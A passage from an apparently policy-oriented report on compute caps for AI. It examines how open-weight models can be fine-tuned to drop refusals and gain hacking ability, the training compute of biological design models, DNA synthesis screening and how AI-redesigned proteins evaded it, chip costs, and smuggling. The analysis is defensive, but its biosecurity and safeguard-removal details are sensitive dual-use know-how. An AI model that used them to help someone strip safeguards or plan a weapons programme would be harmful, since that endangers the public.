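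Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Hacking knowledge would also be hard to filter out, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it cannot help with any model already published.

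### Exposing an ability or adding one

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already holds. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, so a little more training can restore an ability that seemed lost. OpenAI's results fit this view. Gpt-oss improved in biology largely because it stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser, and it gained almost nothing in hacking, where it had never refused. *Deep Ignorance* also supports this view, finding that models were slow to pick up material they had not learned before fine-tuning.

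GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that later training can add a hazardous ability. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. The two models were announced only two months apart. Even if the base model already had the ability in latent form, an ability that only a large training effort can bring out is, for practical purposes, a new one.

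The difference seems to come mostly from the amount and kind of training. Minutes or hours of fine-tuning remove refusals and sharpen existing skills. Long reinforcement learning on well-designed problems can do far more, but Z.ai probably used much more computation on it than 16 chips could supply in two months. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 would have taken 16 chips about a year. A small programme can therefore count on bringing out the capabilities a published model already has. To add much capability in a field where software cannot check the answers, such as laboratory biology, it would also need data and expertise that few people have.

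A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider both possibilities. If fine-tuning only exposes existing abilities, the developer can train away the refusals itself, measure the model's abilities and treat the result as close to the worst case. If fine-tuning adds abilities, that result becomes outdated as others find better training methods. GLM-5.2's parameters were already public when its base model was found to be trainable into a model much better at hacking, which CAISI's July assessment had not predicted. The safer policy is to release a model only if it falls far enough below the danger level to leave room for improvements that nobody has made yet.

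### The debate over open release

The margin matters because a release is permanent. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the parameters loses these options for good, since people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on unmonitored private machines. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it could not control how people modified or used its own model once the parameters were public.

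Open release has substantial benefits. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open models also tend to be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Some safety research, such as *Deep Ignorance*, requires access to a model's parameters, and AISI does research of this kind.

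Supporters also argue that defenders against hacking need strong models as much as attackers do. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 an "open shield" and offered to scan public software projects for flaws. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after American models had refused to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

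Papadatos has the stronger argument in this exchange where the hazard is severe. Open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's figures, and defenders with access to those closed models can use that time to repair their software. The argument for open defence is even weaker in biology, because nobody can protect a population by installing an update. Releasing models well below the danger level has real benefits and adds little risk, which was roughly OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss.

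Governments have not settled on a policy for open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's two weeks of testing with selected security partners as a temporary guardrail, unlike the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly left out open ones, but by August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. An international agreement could stop further releases, and the earlier it did, the weaker the best open model in circulation would be.

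## Specialised biological and chemical design models

A biological or chemical weapons programme could also use biological design models, which learn from DNA, protein or molecular data instead of text. Developers build these models mostly to design new medicines, vaccines and enzymes. Training even the largest of them took a small fraction of the computation used to train a leading language model.

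### What the models take in and produce

Many biological design models work like language models, but are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. A model that learns to predict missing letters in millions of natural sequences picks up patterns that evolution has preserved. It can then estimate whether a mutation would damage a gene, or write new sequences that resemble natural ones. Other models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, or propose a protein that binds to a given target. Chemistry models do similar work with small molecules, which include most ordinary drugs.

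Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and universities produced the great majority. The models can be small because their task is narrow. ProtModernBERT, a protein model from 2026, has a vocabulary of 30 tokens, compared with 50,368 for the English-language model it is based on. ProtModernBERT trained on 137 billion tokens, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

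### Training compute and cluster size

Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, has the largest published figure for training compute. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues put it at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They estimate 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3, a protein model, which agrees with the "over 10^24" in Biohub's *ESM3*. They estimate 6 × 10^23 FLOP for xTrimo, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap.

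Two newer protein models used less training compute than ESM3. Biohub's *ESMC 600M* (2026) reports 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest ESMC model, less than a quarter of ESM3's total. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a 46-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives at most 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the true figure is lower because ProGen3 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

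Developers of chemistry models rarely publish their compute, so the last row of the table uses an illustrative model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. The ProtModernBERT figure comes from *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026). The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from applying the formula to its 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, as before.

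| Model | Works on | Training compute | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 years | 263 days | 26 days |
| ESM3, 98B | proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 125 days | 13 days |
| xTrimo, 100B | proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 years | 70 days | 7 days |
| ESMC, 6B | proteins | 2.37 × 10^23 | 173 days | 28 days | 3 days |
| Evo 2, 7B | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | 68 days | 11 days | 1 day |
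| ESMC, 600M | proteins | 2.17 × 10^22 | 16 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| Evo 1, 7B | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | 9 days | 35 hours | 4 hours |
| ProtModernBERT, 140M | proteins | 5.8 × 10^20 | 10 hours | 1.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Small chemistry model (illustration) | molecules | 6 × 10^18 | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |

Only the three largest models would take more than a year to train on the unmonitored cluster in Scher and colleagues' draft. A site with about 100 H100s, just under Miotti's licensing threshold, could train any of them within nine months.

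Real training runs are slower than the table's assumptions imply. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* records that xTrimo's developers used 768 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from January 18 to June 30, 2023. That is about 240 H100-equivalents for 163 days, over five times the implied duration. Evo 2's developers had 2,048 H100s, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale*. Even if a small team took five times as long as the table suggests, 16 chips could train a model like Evo 1 in under two months.

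Many projects skip most of this work. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

### Whether larger models design better

A cap on model size would still withhold valuable capabilities if larger biology models were much more capable than smaller ones, as some developers think they are. Biohub's page on ESM3 describes new abilities emerging as protein models grow, and Brixi and colleagues found that the larger Evo 2 model completed genes better than the smaller one.

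The gains are uneven, however. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. The scaling laws of language models transfer only partly to biology, because biological data differ from molecule to cell to organism, while text has a fairly stable grammar and vocabulary. Martínez and colleagues compared five small protein models and found that one of the less compute-intensive ones usually did best, and that tripling the size of another brought only modest gains. Epoch AI concludes that data limits progress in biology more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for misuse.

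Better model designs are also reducing the compute needed, as they have for language models. ProtModernBERT roughly matches ProtBERT, an older model, with a tenth of the training compute. *dnaHNet* (2026) describes a DNA model that reached the same accuracy as Evo 2's design with 3.75 times less compute. Its advantage grew with scale, but the experiments stopped at 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The full Evo 2 model used over four orders of magnitude more, so the same saving may not hold at that scale.

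The leading developers have not increased their training compute very quickly either. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest protein language models had grown about 3.7x a year since 2021 (range 2x to 6x), and only 2.2x a year for specialised models such as those that predict protein shapes. An agreement that froze biology models at their present size would probably sacrifice little capability, and most of the present risk would remain.

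### Thresholds for biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold for biology models, because one suited to language models would miss them entirely. It required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on models trained with "primarily biological sequence data" from 10^23 FLOP. Developers had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, testing for dangerous abilities and other precautions, but the order did not forbid anything.

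In early 2024, Epoch AI checked the threshold against its database and found that xTrimo exceeded it sixfold and more than a dozen models came within a factor of ten. ESM3, the larger Evo 2 and the largest ESMC would have exceeded it since, while the smaller Evo 2 would have fallen just below it.

The word "primarily" left a gap. Epoch AI pointed out that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have every known protein sequence, about seven billion of them, in its training data and still be trained mostly on text. Neither threshold would have covered such a model.

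No biology-specific compute threshold appears to have replaced the revoked one. The European and Californian thresholds for general models, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, exceed the training compute of every model in the table. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) finds no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools. It proposes "if-then" rules, under which a response agreed in advance takes effect when a tool gains a specified hazardous ability.

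A model's abilities seem a better basis for regulation than FLOP, although they are hard to define. Developers of general models already have capability thresholds for biology, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the wording of one such threshold, taken at face value, would already cover many models. Lowering the compute threshold instead would quickly draw in ordinary research. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover Evo 1 and even a 300-million-parameter ESMC model. Inspectors would also have little chance of noticing an undeclared run that used 16 chips for nine days.

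### What the designs have achieved

The first widely noticed warning came from chemistry in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their drug-discovery software could also propose toxic molecules. It produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours on the company's own server, which showed how little computing the task required. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the work did not establish how many of them anyone could produce or use.

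In 2025, researchers used the Evo biology models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), 16 of the 285 designs tested worked, and the working viruses did not affect unrelated strains of bacteria. Arc Institute calls them the first AI-designed organisms validated by experiment. The viruses have only 11 genes. Researchers hope to use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

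Success rates are much higher for single proteins. Biohub (2026) tested proteins designed to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound their target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-based designs. The computer search took days, whereas finding a drug candidate usually takes three to four years.

These are real advances in design, and the phage result is the most relevant to misuse because some of the designed viruses could reproduce. However, the work involved a simple virus from a very well studied group, and about 94% of the designs failed. No comparable result has been made public for a virus that infects people, partly because the developers of Evo 2 kept such viruses out of its training data.

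### From a design to a weapon

A design model can only learn what its data contain. Epoch AI notes that public databases hold billions of protein sequences but include detailed descriptions of function for only a small subset. Laboratories add to that knowledge slowly. The main collection of experimentally determined protein structures grew by 6.5% between 2022 and 2023, while a leading DNA database grew by 31%. Properties that depend on a whole organism, such as how a disease spreads, are even harder to infer from sequence alone.

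Somebody therefore has to test the designs. The phage researchers could do this quickly and safely because bacteria grow overnight in a dish. For a weapon, the equivalent tests would be slow, dangerous and hard to conceal, and tests on a harmless substitute might give misleading results. Better models reduce the number of designs to test, as the results for single proteins suggest, but testing is still necessary.

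Design models offer little help with the later stages, production and delivery. In the 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed, and its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. States have overcome these problems with large staffs and years of work. Production and delivery also leave more for inspectors to find than 16 chips do.

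A team could skip design and copy a known threat. It would face much the same obstacles in the laboratory, and a language model's advice would probably help it more than a design model would. Design models matter most to a programme that wants something new, which is the most difficult goal and requires the most testing.

### Experts and AI agents

For most of their history, design models were useful mainly to specialists, because a user had to install the software, find chips to run it on, prepare the inputs and judge which of many outputs to test experimentally. These requirements, not a shortage of tools, limited the models' use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

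General AI agents now do much of the computer work. When Biohub released its newest protein models in May 2026, Phylo (2026), which sells an AI agent for biologists, announced the same day that its customers could use them from a chat window with "no setup, no GPU provisioning, no model files to manage". This is advertising, but the claim is plausible because agents now handle far harder software tasks. Researchers have also begun to measure how much design tools add to an agent's abilities, for example in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026).

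Non-experts can therefore now run these tools, but expertise still matters more for the steps that follow. Somebody has to recognise a worthless result, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models gained no measurable advantage on the complete process. Agents may soon provide more of the judgement, but they will take longer to take over the physical laboratory work.

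This dispute matters less for an agreement between states, because a clandestine government programme would employ experts from the start and would benefit even from tools that help only experts.

### Data exclusion and controlled access

Because chips are a weak control here, safeguards have to work at other points, and few exist so far. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models it surveyed, and for 1.4% excluding leading language models. It found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of all the models.

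Data exclusion leaves hazardous material out of training, much as filtering does for language models. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues then found that the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and that when they tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. However, exclusion has proved partly reversible when people can retrain a model, so it gives more lasting protection if the developer also keeps the parameters private.

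Controlled access does that, but it is rare in the field. Only 3.8% of the surveyed models are available solely through an online interface that the developer can control, while 23% have open weights and 46% come with their training data. The largest ESM3 model has controlled access. Evo 2 is completely open, and people have downloaded it more than 100,000 times. Openness has brought clear benefits, including studies of Alzheimer's disease and a compact model distilled from Evo 2 that needs 500 times less time and memory for some analyses. A general rule against open release would greatly harm science.

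A narrower rule would restrict new results that link sequences to dangerous properties. If a secret programme is limited mainly by data on function, this rule would hold it back more than any plausible limit on chips, and it would affect few researchers. It could not recall results that laboratories have already published, and a state could still slowly produce its own data through experiments.

### Screening of synthetic DNA

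Most laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which compare each order with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is. This screening works regardless of which model produced a design or how many chips trained it.

AI design threatened to weaken this control. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that some screening programs missed hazardous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them, and the programs' developers issued repairs. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the repaired programs on short fragments. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The repairs have held up, but a truly novel design might not resemble any known sequence, and Horvitz also calls for new methods that do not depend on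 such resemblance.

The rules are also getting stricter under a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a program that a government institute has verified. Benchtop machines that make DNA will have to block any job that a verified program has not approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

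The American policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a later president could revise the policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers could do so. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

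An international agreement could make screening of DNA orders universal at much lower cost than inspecting every small cluster. Screening would be most effective against individuals and small groups, who have to buy their DNA from suppliers. A government could avoid screening by making its own DNA, and its remaining obstacles would be the laboratory work, production and delivery.

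## Cheaper hardware and the supply of untracked chips

The cluster sizes given so far are in H100-equivalents, a fixed unit of computing. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, and a buyer in 2026 gets the same computing from fewer chips for less money. A cap of 16 H100-equivalents still permits the same amount of computing, but more people can afford to break it, and a site of a given capacity needs less power and space.

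### Price, power, precision and memory

Price is the best-measured trend. Epoch AI divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's TPU v6e is the best value on Epoch AI's list, with almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but that figure uses Google's own cost, and outsiders could not buy the chip at that price.

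Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the gain in operations per watt at 40% a year, while its earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling every three years, or about 26% a year. The gain from the H100 to Blackwell, roughly two years later, was closer to the lower figure. An H100 draws 700 watts, while the GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws up to 1,200 watts and is about 2.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, so it performs about 1.5 times as many operations per watt.

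Chips move to lower precision in steps rather than at a steady yearly rate. They went from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. A cap measured in H100-equivalents does not tighten to offset such a step. If developers learn to train large models well with 4-bit numbers, a cluster at the 16-chip limit could therefore reach 10^24 FLOP in one year instead of two. This trend must end soon, because numbers with only one or two bits can represent very few values.

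Memory per chip has grown by about 50% a year, from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in the GB300, the newest Blackwell chip on wide sale. With more memory per chip, fewer chips are needed to hold a model. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which requires nine H100s but only three GB300s. The H100-equivalent ignores memory, so 16 H200s count the same as 16 H100s even though they have 76% more memory. Speed alone also understates what newer chips can do when running a model. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

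### Matching 16 and 1,000 H100s in 2026

The table uses a Blackwell chip for 2026 because Nvidia has only recently begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin. The chip is the GB200, since the newer GB300 is no faster with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $37,000 for a GB200, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The last row doubles the chips' own power to allow for servers, networking and cooling, following a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

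| | 16 H100s | GB200s to match | 1,000 H100s | GB200s to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 16 | 7 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Price of the chips | $416,000 | $260,000 | $26 million | $15 million |
| Power of the chips | 11 kW | 8 kW | 700 kW | 480 kW |
| Power of the whole site | 22 kW | 17 kW | 1.4 MW | 1 MW |

Sixteen bare H100s at this price cost somewhat less than the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues gave in 2025, but a working cluster costs more than its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that large sites spend $30 billion on computing hardware per gigawatt of server power. At Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, each H100-equivalent uses 0.85 kW of server power. This works out to about $25,500 per H100-equivalent, or roughly $410,000 for 16 and $26 million for 1,000. A small buyer might pay more for each server but could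 do without much of the networking.

Manufacturers also sell newer chips in units with more computing power, and Blackwell chips commonly come in servers of eight or racks of 72. One server has about 20 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have to declare it under the strictest draft. One rack has about 180, which exceeds Miotti's licensing threshold, and six racks exceed Aguirre's reporting threshold.

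If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, computing capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $68,000 in 2030, before inflation. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate gives a range of $40,000 to $107,000. At these prices, many individuals could afford the capacity of 16 H100s, although software progress of 3x a year would lower the cost of a given capability far more.

### Consumer graphics cards

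Gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and some people use them for AI. Epoch AI leaves them out of its chip counts, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis of enforcement. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999. According to its published specifications, it has about a fifth of an H100's speed for 8-bit training. Matching the speed of 16 H100s would take about 76 cards and cost roughly $150,000 at the launch price, which looks cheaper than Blackwell.

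In practice the 76 RTX 5090s would do much less, because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results. H100s do this over a special link with seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the ordinary connection inside a computer and the only one the RTX 5090 has. The cards would also have to be spread across many machines, and could spend much of their time idle, waiting for results from other cards. Each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so a large model has to be split into more pieces, which requires more exchanges. The cards would draw about 44 kW, four times as much as 16 H100s.

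Consumer cards are therefore good substitutes in jobs that fit on one or a few cards. A single RTX 5090 could train the small illustrative chemistry model from the previous section in about eight hours. Fine-tuning small language models is also practical. Training a general model with 10^24 FLOP is not, at least until someone finds a way to train well with much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods, and possibly research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

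Extending the cap to gaming cards would be difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. They also propose that governments monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is several times the speed of a gaming card. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms instead, so that ordinary computers never become dangerous enough to need monitoring.

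### Who owns the existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much AI hardware is unaccounted for. Companies had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of them to named owners, 1.12 million to Chinese buyers, and 3.36 million to a mixed category of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They describe these totals as chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller.

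The unexplained remainder of about a million H100-equivalents does not mean that a million chips are in secret buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what, and nobody has checked serial numbers. Its "other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated this category by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Many chips were also still on their way to a data centre. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* guesses that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025.

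The figure of one million could also be too low as an upper bound on hidden computing, because it covers only chips that no known company owns. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country a chip is in or what it is used for, so a government could take chips from a company whose purchases are fully accounted for.

The figure is almost no reassurance about small clusters. At the two central rates of software progress, the earlier estimates for the biology hazard at the end of 2026 were 100 to 620 H100-equivalents, at most 0.06% of a million. Even a register covering 99.99% of the 20.2 million would miss about 2,000, enough for 126 clusters of 16. Ownership data are much more useful for ruling out very large secret sites and deciding where to begin an inventory. Epoch AI finds that five American companies control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing, so inspectors could account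 for most of it by starting with them.

### Smuggled chips

Some untracked chips reached China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Known cases range from a student with six chips to a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware amounts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as suggesting that at least half of the chips did. A plea deal in a smaller case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

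Public allegations of smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25% influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000. A second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and the amounts they trade, gave about 700,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well given how uncertain both are.

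Other evidence suggests a similar scale. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found online listings in China that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap can have innocent causes, but it is consistent with the other evidence of smuggling.

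Leakage would probably be lower than these numbers under an agreement that China had joined. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise, and the buyers include ordinary companies that want computing for business. A party to the agreement would have to ban such a market. But a clandestine programme would need only a small fraction of the chips sold there. One seller told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is about as many as in some of the clusters estimated for the biology hazard.

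### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

An agreement could control new chips much more reliably, because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow every AI chip from the factory to a declared site. China would have to open its growing chip industry to the inspectors as well.

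Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this kind of tracking works at any threshold, whether 16 chips or 16,000, because inspectors follow each chip individually. However, a lower cap makes stealing a few chips in transit more worthwhile. Secret chip factories might also become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a hazardous model, but a factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

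Inspectors would have to trace chips sold before the agreement through sales records and owners' declarations. The strictest draft gives governments 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but projects that the search for clusters between 16 and 100 will last into the second year. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to the objection that old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. They add that a cluster of old H100s can train the same model however many newer chips exist elsewhere.

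The longer negotiations last, the harder it will be to find untracked chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, each year's sales will exceed those of all earlier years combined, and the total stock will grow about 2.5-fold a year. If inspectors missed the same share of that stock, the amount they missed would grow just as fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

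### A halt to production

Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under monitoring and stop it only where monitoring was impossible. They mention a complete halt as an alternative if tracking failed. A halt would deprive everyone of new chips for harmless uses, but it would also end improvements in price, power, precision and memory. A clandestine buyer would have to compete for existing chips, probably at rising prices. Their draft would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which would bring part of this benefit without a halt.

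Hidden chips would also wear out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips last only a few years, while Epoch AI calls the exact lifetime "a matter of controversy". Commercial experience is a poor guide because companies often replace working chips with better ones. After a halt there would be nothing better to buy, so owners would run old chips until they failed. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would shrink to about 590 after five years and 350 after ten. The draft would make repairs harder by counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and by banning unauthorised resale of their parts.

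Even so, software progress of only 1.1x a year would make up for the chips a hidden cluster loses at that rate, and software has historically improved about 3x a year. Waiting for hidden chips to age therefore works only if the agreement also nearly stops research into better algorithms.

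## Engineering know-how and talent

The training times in earlier sections assume a team that keeps its chips working all year and gets the run right on the first attempt. Few people have managed this at 10^24 FLOP, and much of what they know is tacit. *Learning to build the bomb*, a Physics Today article on where states find nuclear weapons workers, defines explicit knowledge as anything people can put into words or symbols and hand over in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be, so it spreads at least partly through contact between people. For example, training code is explicit knowledge, but the ability to recognise from the early shape of an error curve that a run will fail is largely tacit.

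### States, companies and small groups

A lack of tacit knowledge delays some clandestine programmes more than others, depending on who runs them. A state with its own AI industry could probably assemble fifty or a hundred people who have trained large models by paying or compelling them to leave companies and universities. A state without such an industry would have to recruit abroad or spend years training its own people. Either state would have to hide the absence of researchers whose colleagues expect them to publish.

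An AI company that breaks the rules has less to learn than other violators because it already has a working team, tested code, private data and records of failed experiments. It could move a dozen engineers to a forbidden project without hiring anyone, though any of them could become a whistleblower.

A small non-state group might have five to twenty members, of whom perhaps one or two have worked on a large training run. Salaries are one obstacle to hiring more experienced people. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ten people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, several times the price of 16 H100s.

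However, people who believe in a project can be willing to work on it without pay. In 2022 EleutherAI, a collective made up largely of volunteers, trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, on 96 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about six weeks on the usual assumptions. But EleutherAI worked in the open, so its members could ask anyone for advice, and a cloud company supplied the chips.

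### What the published recipe leaves out

The best public record of what goes wrong in a large run is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model that Meta built to match GPT-3 and released in 2022. The paper has 19 authors. Meta trained the model on 992 A100s for about two months, about twice as long as it would have taken without interruptions. Hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. Several times the model's error rose sharply, and the engineers often had to guess why. They went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

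That was five years ago, and developers have since learned to prevent much of this trouble. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 without any irrecoverable jumps in error and without going back to an earlier copy of the model. It also published much of its method, which made some tacit knowledge explicit for everyone else.

Hardware faults matter less on a small cluster because the number of faults grows with the number of chips. In 2024 Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. The table applies the fault rates from this run and another Meta run to smaller clusters.

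| Run | Chips | Interruptions | At the same rate, 16 chips | At the same rate, 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 105 in two months | one every 5 weeks | almost two a day |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | one every 4 months | one every 2 days |

A team with 16 chips could handle faults this rare without a specialist. Smuggled or second-hand chips might fail more often, but even a tenfold higher failure rate would be tolerable.

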